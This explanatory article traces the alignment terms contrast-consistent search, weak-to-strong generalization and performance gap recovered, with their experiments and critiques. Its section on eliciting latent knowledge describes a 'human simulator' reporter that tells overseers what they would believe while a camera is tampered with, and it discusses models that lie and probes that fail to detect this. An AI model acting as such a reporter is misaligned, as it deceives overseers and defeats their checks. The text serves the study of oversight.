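# Contrast-Consistent Search, Weak-to-Strong Generalization and Performance Gap Recovered: The Terms Collin Burns Introduced to AI Alignment

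## The problem of supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors

People train AI systems largely by judging what the systems produce, but some of what future systems produce will be beyond anyone's ability to judge. Collin Burns, a machine-learning researcher, is the first author of two papers that address this problem and that gave three terms to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) presented contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding out whether a statement is true from a language model's internal activity, without being given any correct answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what the title names, which is when a capable model learns from a less capable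 one and ends up better than it. They measured the improvement with a score called performance gap recovered (PGR).

### Learning from what people write and what they approve of

A language model is a neural network that is first trained to predict what comes next in a text, using an enormous collection of human writing. Developers call this stage pretraining. Finetuning is further training on a particular task. If the task has answers known to be correct, developers can finetune the network on those answers, which are called ground-truth labels. For the question "Is 22 + 59 equal to 237?", the ground-truth label is "no".

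Many of the things people want from a chatbot have no set of correct answers to check against. For these, developers collect human ratings of the model's outputs and train a second network, a reward model, to predict the rating a person would give. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and in 2023 Burns and colleagues described it as the main way of steering models at the time.

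Training a model to imitate human text or win human approval does not directly train it to be truthful. A model that imitates human text may repeat a common misconception because a person would probably have written it. A chatbot trained for engagement may learn to produce compelling falsehoods, and even raters who care only about accuracy can't penalize mistakes they don't notice. Burns and colleagues, who described these cases in 2022, attributed the problem to the training objective rather than the models' ability, so they did not expect larger models to fix it.

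Larger models may make the problem worse, since RLHF works only as far as raters can tell good behavior from bad. Suppose an assistant writes a million lines of complicated code. Its supervisors can't reliably tell whether the code does what they asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant's answers about it are honest. Burns described this dilemma in a blog post on the 2022 paper, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*. If developers limit a superhuman model to claims that people can assess, they give up much of what it could do for them. If they allow claims that people can't assess, raters will accept some false ones, and a false claim that convinces the rater gets the same score as a true one.

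### Eliciting latent knowledge

The best-known statement of the problem predates both papers. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report what it knows about things its supervisors can't see, a problem usually called ELK. "Knows" is meant in a fairly weak sense. In a talk also titled *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano gave the example of a model that predicts the next frame of a video. To do that well, it may work out the positions and velocities of the objects on screen. This knowledge is latent in that nobody asked for it and it doesn't appear in the model's output.

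In the report's main example, an AI system called the SmartVault guards a diamond by operating a vault full of sensors and actuators. Its predictor takes in the camera feed and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would show if the system carried them out. People watch predicted videos and say whether the outcome looks good. A model learns to predict their verdicts, and a search procedure then looks for actions whose predicted video people should judge to be good. The actions can be far too complicated for a person to follow.

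Some plans with good-looking videos keep the diamond on its pedestal, but in others a thief swaps it for a fake or tampers with the camera so that it goes on showing a diamond that has left the building. People see the same picture either way. The predictor, however, could hardly have predicted what a tampered camera would show without somehow computing that the tampering took place. Christiano and colleagues had no objection to adding cameras, which would help for a while, but they doubted that this would hold up against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also disliked the idea of owners needing ever more sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. They wanted to be able to ask the predictor what had happened to the diamond.

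So they considered adding a reporter, an extra output on the same network that shares the predictor's computations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The obvious way to train it is to put a weak AI in charge of the vault, so that people can fully understand its plans, including any crude tampering. They then finetune the reporter on questions they can answer with confidence, and hope it will keep answering honestly when the plans become too hard to follow.

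To show how that hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilistic dependencies. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each position in space. The person's net has one variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". One possible reporter, which they call the direct translator, searches the predictor's position variables for the diamond and translates what it finds into a value of the person's variable. Another, the human simulator, uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person would conclude from seeing them, and reports that.

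The two reporters give identical answers on the training questions because the people who wrote the labels understood what was going on. Their loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is therefore also identical, so training does not favor the direct translator. If the people got even one label wrong, the human simulator has lower loss because it copies the mistake. Then a stronger AI takes over the vault and finds a theft that nobody could spot on video. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe. With the human simulator, the search procedure again chooses plans that fool people.

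ARC wrote that it was not obvious whether real training would produce the human simulator. It rejected the strategy anyway because it was looking for one that works in the worst case. Its method was a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" needs only one plausible scenario to defeat it.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, later proved a version of the worry. They count an answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ as honest if the system itself finds no other answer more probable:

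$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y=y \mid o) \ \ge\ \Pr\nolimits_A(Y=\hat y \mid o) \quad \text{for every alternative } \hat y,$$

where the probabilities are the system's own and $o$ is what it observes. Truthfulness is a separate matter of whether $Y$ really equals $y$. The two coincide for a system that is capable enough and has enough information, so correct feedback can encourage honesty as far as the evaluator can check. Beyond that point the results are discouraging. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every system that is optimal by the evaluator's feedback, in training and outside it, is an "evaluation simulator", which is the human simulator with any kind of evaluator in the human's place. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator, provided that the method has no preference between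 equally capable systems.

The theorem shows that feedback on behavior alone cannot guarantee honesty, but it doesn't give the probability that a system will be dishonest. It also assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so it leaves out the problem of translating between two different pictures of the world, which ARC considered a crucial part of ELK.

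### Looking inside the model

The remaining option is to look inside the network. As a neural network processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers called activations (or "hidden states"), which researchers with access to the model can record. A probe is a small classifier that learns to sort inputs by their activations, for instance into true and false statements, while the model stays unchanged. Probes trained on ground-truth labels work fairly well. In the 2022 paper, classifiers with access to labels averaged about 84% accuracy over five models and ten sets of questions, and Burns and colleagues treated that as the upper limit for their own method.

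A probe trained on human answers, though, learns what people believe, even when they are wrong. CCS was an attempt to train a probe without labels. Burns argued in his post that a method that doesn't rely on human judgment has no obvious reason to fail where human judgment does, so its success on questions people can check is at least some evidence that it works on questions they can't.

Burns placed the work close to ELK but did not adopt ARC's standard of a worst-case guarantee. He accepted methods that exploit whatever regularities neural networks happen to have, and he assumed that the model does not actively disguise its internal activity. He still worried about the human simulator, but in a different form. He guessed that the language models of 2022 represented only something like "what a human would say is true", while a superhuman model might also represent what it believes is actually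 true. He wrote that the paper did not show how to tell these apart.

### Words already in use

Alignment researchers already had terms for supervising stronger models before Burns and co-authors added their own. The broadest was scalable oversight, which covers techniques for making human supervisors better at their job. For example, one model can criticize another's output or help break a hard question into pieces that a person can handle. Breaking questions down is the idea behind "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts", a 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues whose title already contrasts a strong learner with a weak overseer. Amplification means giving the expert enough help that the resulting answers are good enough to train on, so the overseer doesn't stay weak. In their 2023 survey of earlier work, Burns and colleagues listed the paper among those that had addressed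 the central difficulty directly but had mostly stayed with theory and toy problems.

Sandwiching is a more closely related proposal for measuring progress, and is credited to Cotra, who co-wrote the ELK report, in 2021 and to Bowman in 2022. It uses a model that is more capable than one group of people at some task and less capable than another. In translation between English and French, for example, people fluent in both languages can judge the model's work properly. The test is whether people who know only one of the languages, using whatever tools and procedures researchers can devise, can get the model to the standard the fluent group would have set. Researchers can check the result against the fluent group's judgments, but no such group will exist once models surpass the best human experts.

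The 2023 experiments are set up much like sandwiching, but a small model, the weak supervisor, replaces the less capable people, and ground-truth labels replace the experts. The experiments were quick to run because they needed no human participants and could use any pair of models. More importantly, they test whether the strong student, the more capable model that learns from the supervisor's labels, can outperform its supervisor even if those labels stay flawed, whereas researchers using sandwiching try to improve the weak group's supervision. Burns and his co-authors had reason to think the student might do better, because a pretrained model that can write complicated code probably already has some grasp of whether the code follows the instructions. The supervisor then only needs to draw out that knowledge, not teach it. ELK starts from the same premise, and they offered their setup as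 a general way to study ELK by experiment.

Other terms came from ordinary machine learning. "Weakly supervised learning" already meant training on unreliable labels, and in "student-teacher training" one model produces the labels for another. The new work differed in using a student much more capable than its teacher. A few earlier studies had used students at least as capable as the teacher, but those students were not pretrained and also learned from ground-truth labels.

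The terms "weak" and "strong" are easy to confuse with an older pair from boosting theory, which dates from around 1990. In boosting, a weak learner is an algorithm that does slightly better than chance, a strong learner can reach any desired accuracy, and combining many weak learners produces a strong one. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" uses the words differently: the strong model exists from the start, and "weak" describes the supervisor that labels its training data. The paper's survey of related work doesn't mention boosting, so the shared words alone are probably weak evidence that it borrowed the terms.

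*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) borrowed an existing kind of probe and introduced a new way to find it, Contrast-Consistent Search, which replaces labels with the constraint that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Burns later wrote that he had not been sure beforehand that any such method would beat random guessing. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) gave a name to the effect in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms that weaker model. It also introduced a score for the effect, Performance Gap Recovered, which is the share of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the same strong model trained on ground truth that the weakly supervised model closes.

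### Burns, his co-authors and what "coined" can mean

Burns was at the University of California, Berkeley, when the CCS paper came out. By the second paper he had moved to OpenAI, where he worked on "superalignment", the company's term for aligning models much smarter than people. He later went to Anthropic. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose him to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced AI models, but within days it gave the post to Chris Fall instead. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org*, reported that Burns was still in onboarding, whereas Khanna (2026), a member of Congress writing to the Commerce Secretary, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* both put his removal four days into his tenure.

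Burns wrote both papers with others. His co-authors on the first were Haotian Ye of Peking University and Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley. Burns is listed first, but a note marks him and Ye as equal contributors. The second, described in the paper as a joint project of OpenAI's Superalignment Generalization team, has twelve authors, including Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. Both papers introduce their terms using "we" and don't say who thought of them. Saying that Burns coined the terms can therefore only mean that he was first author of the papers that introduced them.

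## Contrast-consistent search from 2022 to 2026

Each word in the name describes part of the method. "Contrast" refers to pairs of texts that match except that one answers a question "Yes" and the other answers it "No". "Consistent" means that the probabilities of being true that the probe gives the two texts should add up to 1, such as 0.9 and 0.1. "Search" means that an optimizer looks for a probe that meets this condition.

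### How the method works

CCS turns a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). One of them is true, but nothing in the data indicates which. The researcher runs the language model on both and records its activations at the end of each text, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$.

These activations differ partly because one text is true and the other false, and partly because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove the effect of the final word, CCS takes the average activations of all the "Yes" texts, $\mu^+$, and subtracts them from each "Yes" text. It does the same for the "No" texts:

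$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-.$$

The probe is $p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b)$. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds everything up, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. The weights $\theta$ pick out a direction in the space of activations. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to minimize the average, over all pairs, of

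$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The squared difference is the consistency loss and the squared minimum is the confidence loss. Suppose the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.2. The consistency loss is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$, the confidence loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and the total is 0.05. CCS then averages its two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", 0.9 and $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. The average is 0.85, so CCS answers "Yes".

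A useless probe could minimize either loss alone. Outputting 0.5 for every text gives a consistency loss of 0 but a confidence loss of 0.25, while outputting 0 for every text gives a confidence loss of 0 but a consistency loss of 1.

The two losses together don't determine which side means "true". A probe that gave "Yes" 0.2 and "No" 0.9 would have the same loss of 0.05 but give the opposite answer. In their tests, Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and kept the better one. This takes only one bit of information from the labels, but it also means that CCS can never score below 50%. They suggested that conjunctions could in principle replace this step, since joining a true statement to a false one with "and" gives a false statement.

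### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, covering topics such as review sentiment, news topics, story endings and common-sense reasoning. They mainly compared CCS with "calibrated zero-shot", in which the model is asked directly and the threshold is shifted so that half of its answers fall on each side. The last column gives the results of the probe trained with labels, which served as the upper limit.

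| Model | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Labeled probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The means leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. More than half of the four-point gain came from T5, and CCS did worse than zero-shot on RoBERTa. CCS's accuracy varied about half as much as zero-shot accuracy when the prompt wording changed. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, so CCS was probably finding something more general than a quirk of each dataset.

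Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS would keep working when a model's answers were wrong. They began each prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, hoping that the model would imitate them. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the other five models hardly reacted to the prefix. Huben (2022), in *My reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, pointed out that a test which fails to mislead most of the models can't show much about robustness. Burns and colleagues also noted that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so UnifiedQA may just have been reacting to an unusual input.

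In a result that became important later, Burns and colleagues also applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences between the two halves of each pair. PCA finds the direction along which data vary most, without any consistency requirement, yet it reached 70.1% accuracy, about one point less than CCS. They took this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature inside models and therefore easy to find. It also suggests that CCS's accuracy came mostly from the contrast pairs and that the consistency loss added rather little.

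### Burns's case for scaling it up

In his forum post, Burns sketched how a method like CCS might read the beliefs of a superhuman language model, which he called GPT-n. He expected GPT-n to represent whether statements are true because this helps it predict text. For example, a prompt might contain several questions that are too hard for any person, each followed by the correct answer. A good enough model should predict that the next answer will also be correct, which requires working out what that answer is.

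Burns guessed that GPT-n would represent only a few things that behave like truth, including its own beliefs and human opinion. CCS could find one, then look for another uncorrelated with it, and so on until it had found them all. He usually imagined needing one to three more bits of information to pick out the model's own beliefs, and he thought even ten bits, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would be manageable.

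Those bits could come from more tests that need no labels. On questions that only GPT-n can answer, the feature for human opinion should give probabilities near 50%, while the feature for GPT-n's beliefs should give probabilities near 0% or 100%. If GPT-n also represented what a misaligned AI would say, Burns hoped to recognize that feature because a liar has to keep track of when it is lying.

Commenters on the post questioned both parts of the plan. One noted that people are often confident and wrong, particularly when they think they have seen all the evidence, as the owners of a vault would if someone had tampered with its camera. Another doubted that the list would be short, because a model might store facts in groups, such as things that Democrats believe and Republicans don't. These groups could be combined in an enormous number of ways, each giving another feature that is consistent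 under negation.

### Many directions

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger (2023) tried to count the truth-like directions that CCS could find. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. He ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, until he had 20 probes. Accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, it went from 92% to 91% after he removed the first direction. Roger concluded that CCS finds one of many truth-like directions, and that choosing among them and their combinations would take at least 20 bits of information.

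The CCS team agreed in a reply that the direction wasn't unique, but disputed that this implied many different features. Suppose that all true statements sit at the point $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ and all false ones at $(-1, -1, \dots, -1)$. Every coordinate then separates them perfectly, and the coordinates are at right angles to each other, but they all give the same answers, so twenty such directions would amount to one feature. Roger had also found that removing a single direction, the line from the average false statement to the average true one, reduced the accuracy of both CCS and labeled probes to about 50%. The CCS team took this as a sign that there was just one truth-like feature. Roger's experiment can't settle the question, because he measured the probes' accuracy and not whether they disagreed with each other.

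Roger's other findings were harder to answer. Untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets, partly because the scoring keeps the better of the two readings. The CCS team agreed that random probes were a fairer baseline than 50%, but pointed out that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors. On questions outside the training set, the CCS loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is what a probe gets by outputting 0.4 for everything. So although the probe's answers were mostly right, its outputs were not the consistent probabilities the method was supposed to find. GPT-J was a particular problem because adding "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much less accurate at the model's last layer, where Burns and colleagues had taken their activations. Roger recommended using earlier layers for models of this type.

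### Features that are not truth

A team at Google DeepMind went after the idea behind the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies it perfectly. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The property could be anything, such as having an even number of letters. Now define a probe by

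$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q).$$

The consistency loss is $[h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))]^2 = 0$. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the confidence loss is also 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answers are $h(q)$.

The proof doesn't show that CCS will learn such a probe. A linear probe may be unable to compute the property from the activations, and training may favor a different one. But the proof does show that low loss alone is no reason to think the probe has found knowledge, so if CCS finds truth, it must be because truth happens to be easy to find.

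To make another feature easier for CCS to find, Farquhar and colleagues took prompts that asked whether a movie review was positive or negative and randomly added the word "Banana" to the end of half of them and "Shed" to the other half. They used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. CCS classified the reviews well without the extra words, but its accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% when they were added. Many of the 50 training runs, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. PCA also picked up the extra words.

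Real data doesn't look like this, so the team also tried more natural distractions. In one prompt, a character called Alice correctly answers questions about the topic of a text, except that she always gives the wrong answer when the text is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's answers on companies while classifying other topics fairly well. In a similar experiment, Alice states her opinion of a review. Farquhar and colleagues cautioned that the probe might track her opinion or might only detect whether two words in the prompt match. In either case, it wasn't tracking the sentiment of the review.

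They also rejected Burns's hope that a model would have only a few truth-like features. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe should help a model predict internet text, and each of those sets of beliefs is roughly consistent under negation. This seems a stronger objection than Roger's 20 directions, because these features do give different answers. But it remains a conjecture about how models store beliefs, and the experiments show only that CCS can pick up a distraction that researchers added.

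In January 2024, a reviewer on the forum where Burns had posted wrote that they had expected the method to fail, and credited Burns with doing the experiments when others were skeptical. The reviewer also said the paper had brought the idea of finding knowledge without labels to a much larger audience. But they called the results "somewhat overstated", attributed them mainly to the contrast pairs, and no longer considered plain CCS especially promising. A commenter agreed that people had badly overrated the experiments, but thought the ideas in Burns's post had held up.

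### Repairs and new uses

Later work helps explain why CCS tends to find whatever is prominent. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7b with one loss at a time. On a dataset of statements about cities, full CCS reached 99% accuracy, the confidence loss alone 98%, and the consistency loss alone 70%. The confidence loss was only meant to rule out the answer "0.5 for everything", but when they removed it and blocked that answer by other means, accuracy did not recover.

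Their explanation is that confident outputs require large values of $\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x)$, so the confidence loss pushes the probe toward directions along which the activations vary a lot. Without it, the probe can satisfy the consistency loss by choosing a direction with almost no variation, where all outputs are close to 0.5 and each pair trivially adds up to about one. Schouten and Bloem proposed measuring consistency relative to the variation in each direction. This turns the search into an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution that doesn't depend on random starting weights. Accuracy stayed about the same as with CCS. The change makes the method more predictable, but it can't help when the contrast pairs differ in several ways at once, which is how Schouten and Bloem explained why CCS was unreliable on some datasets. Average accuracy on their nine datasets ranged from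 roughly chance to 100%.

Other researchers have changed the loss, extended the method from yes-or-no questions to rankings, or sorted the pairs into clusters and normalized each cluster separately, so that a distraction like Alice's opinion has less effect. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) gave 16 models, including versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, matched pairs of harmful and safe statements. They checked whether reversing a statement's meaning also reversed a CCS probe's classification. In the larger models, probes at 28% of layers separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy. Replacing "not" with the meaningless "ttt" made the scores of the better models worse, so their probes were responding to the negation itself. Sadiekh and colleagues interpret the scores as a measure of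 what a model believes. Given the banana experiment, it's safer to conclude only that the model represents the two kinds of statement differently.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that the direction can also stop working partway through a conversation. They ran CCS 100 times on Gemma 3 27B and kept the 70 probes that scored at least 90% on simple factual questions. They then preceded the questions with a long conversation in which the model discussed its own consciousness or came to describe itself as a god. The probes' accuracy often fell below chance, even on simple facts unrelated to the conversation. The model itself still answered 95% of the general factual questions correctly. Probes trained on labels stayed more accurate on general facts, but they too reversed on questions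 about the topic of the conversation.

### Unsupervised elicitation

By 2025 researchers were using a broader term, unsupervised elicitation, for getting a model to apply what it already knows without giving it labels. Burns co-authored the paper that did most to establish the term, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), most of whose authors were at Anthropic. They described CCS as one of the most representative earlier methods and agreed with Farquhar and colleagues that its main weakness was that too many features satisfy a simple consistency check.

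Their replacement, internal coherence maximization (ICM), doesn't use a probe. It searches for a complete set of labels $D$ that the model itself finds coherent, by maximizing

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)) - I(D).$$

The sum measures how well the pretrained model can predict each label $y_i$ given all the other labeled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one math problem both marked correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape a bad start. The researchers then finetune the model on the final labels.

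Wen and colleagues compared ICM with CCS on Llama 3.1 models, using the best layer and the better reading for CCS. ICM scored 77.0% to CCS's 67.0% at checking math solutions, 90.9% to 63.0% on a test of common misconceptions, and 68.0% to 53.0% at judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. On the first two tasks, ICM came within about a percentage point of finetuning on ground-truth labels. They also used a version of ICM to train a reward model for an assistant built on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding.

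ICM still depends on the right concept being salient to the model. Wen and colleagues invented a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. The 2026 paper *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It treats ICM, debate between models and related techniques as ways of finding the behavior that, taken as a whole, is most probable under a pretrained model, and proves that this works when the model's prior is already a good approximation of the truth about the task.

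Roger, by then at Anthropic, co-authored *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026), which tested how far CCS and other standard methods can be trusted on Llama 3.1. The researchers did not run ICM itself, but they included a method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. When they added a character who agreed with one of two math solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Changes of punctuation or verb tense, which are presumably less prominent to the model, reduced accuracy much less. Nearly every method sorted a set of political claims by political leaning, even when the researchers prompted the model to judge whether the claims were factually correct.

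Real training data may also be imbalanced. Someone looking for malicious code, for instance, will have mostly harmless examples. CCS did markedly worse when every math solution in its training data was correct. Oddly, it did as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong. When Canavan and colleagues mixed math problems with political value judgments that have no correct answer, all the methods were about as confident about the value judgments as about the math. Training on easy labeled questions or combining many probes helped only in some cases.

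Canavan and colleagues could see these failures because they had the correct answers. People would use unsupervised elicitation when they don't have the answers, for example to detect an AI breaking the law in ways no person would notice. A probe that had learned the wrong feature could then go undetected until it caused serious harm.

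## Weak-to-strong generalization and performance gap recovered as defined in December 2023

CCS was an attempt to do without human labels. On December 14, 2023, Burns and colleagues published a paper in which they went back to using labels but expected many of them to be wrong. OpenAI announced a grants program the same day.

### The problem and the phenomenon

Burns and colleagues used "weak-to-strong" in two easily confused terms. The weak-to-strong learning problem is how a weak supervisor can oversee a much smarter model. People supervising superhuman AI would be one case. A small language model supervising a large one is another, which researchers can already study. Weak-to-strong generalization is the effect in which the stronger model, the student, outperforms its supervisor. This can happen while the problem is still far from solved, since a student may beat its supervisor and still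 fall far short of what it could do with correct labels.

The student could learn to copy its supervisor, including its mistakes, or it could learn to give the correct answer even when that contradicts the labels. In a talk a few days before the paper came out, Burns said he had conflicting intuitions about which to expect. The student is trained to imitate the weak model's predictions, so imitation would be a natural result. But neural networks have often generalized better than researchers expected, and it also seemed natural for a model to give its own best answer.

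### Three models for each experiment

Every experiment trains three models on the same task. The weak supervisor is a small pretrained model finetuned on ground-truth labels. For the language tasks, it trains on half of the dataset and then labels the other half. Its labels are probabilities, such as a 70% chance that an answer is correct.

The strong student is a larger pretrained model finetuned on those weak labels. In "naive" finetuning, the student simply learns to match them. The strong ceiling is another copy of the larger model, finetuned on ground-truth labels. Its performance is meant to represent the larger model's full capability on the task.

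All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had only gone through pretraining. The largest had used about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. The family doesn't include GPT-2 or GPT-3.5, so "a GPT-2-level supervisor" means a small model in that family that is about as capable as GPT-2.

### The formula and its limits

Performance gap recovered compares the three models' scores on the same test:

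$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered 15 points of a 30-point gap, and PGR is $15/30 = 0.5$. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

The formula has several weaknesses that Burns and colleagues didn't include in their discussion of limitations. One is that the score becomes unstable when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling. With a supervisor at 88% and a ceiling at 90%, a student at 89% has a PGR of 0.5, and one point more or less changes that to 1 or 0. On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about one point, so chance alone could easily cause such a change. With a supervisor at 60% and a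 ceiling at 90%, one point changes PGR by only 0.03. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiments with openly available models, left out four datasets because all three models were almost perfect on them.

PGR can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. With the same endpoints of 88% and 90%, a student at 87% has a PGR of −0.5, and one at 91% has a PGR of 1.5. In a February 2024 talk, Burns and Izmailov attributed scores above 1 to random noise, since the ceiling is meant to represent the best possible performance on the task. But whether it does depends on how well the researchers trained the ceiling model. If poor training had left the ceiling at 80% in the first example, PGR would have been $15/20 = 0.75$ instead of 0.5 for the same student.

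The biggest limitation is that all three scores require ground-truth labels, which people won't have for tasks that only a superhuman model can do. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this and used the labels for scientific purposes. They also checked their results against ground truth many times while developing their methods. This risks tuning the methods to the evaluation data, so they left GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of development.

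When an audience member asked how anyone would know whether a model had generalized as intended, Burns said he strongly suspected researchers could estimate this without labels. For example, they could check whether the training data fit several generalizations that made very different predictions. If so, they probably shouldn't trust the result. He described this as mostly future work.

### What the experiments found

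The researchers used three kinds of task. For the first, they turned 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best move. The third was reward modeling, in which the model had to predict which of two chatbot responses a human rater had preferred. The data for this task came from the training of ChatGPT's reward models.

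| Task | PGR with naive finetuning | Effect of a larger student | Method that helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the models are close in size | PGR falls | Bootstrapping |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | PGR stays low | Generative finetuning |

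Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every combination of dataset and model pair, but how much they improved depended heavily on the task. The results were worst on reward modeling, the closest of the three tasks to how developers align chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They could not explain why reward modeling was so much harder than the language tasks.

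On the language tasks, naive finetuning typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, but the median PGR was only about 25% with the smallest supervisor in the study and the largest student.

### Three ways to raise the score

The confidence loss lets the student disagree with its supervisor. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the student gives to "yes" on question $x$, and $f_w(x)$ the weak supervisor's probability. The student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1, is $\hat f_t(x)$. Training minimizes

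$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big),$$

where CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target. This amounts to training the student on a mixture of the supervisor's answer and its own. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, while the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the value used for the largest students, the target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$. The supervisor's label leaned toward "no", but training now pushes the student slightly further toward "yes".

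The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero, so the student initially learns only from the supervisor, and grows over the first fifth of training. The method also adjusts the cutoff for rounding so that half of the answers in each batch count as "yes", which suits these datasets because the researchers had balanced them. This adjustment stops the student from moving toward the same answer for everything, but it is practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

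With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The paper also reports a PGR of nearly 80% for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor. Burns and colleagues' announcement said the resulting model typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so even a PGR this high left it well short of GPT-4. The method did slightly worse than naive finetuning for smaller students, and it hurt performance on a few datasets. It partly resembles CCS, whose confidence term tends to pick out whatever distinction is already prominent in a model. Here the weak labels point the student toward the right task, but the loss reinforces the student's confident answers even when they are wrong.

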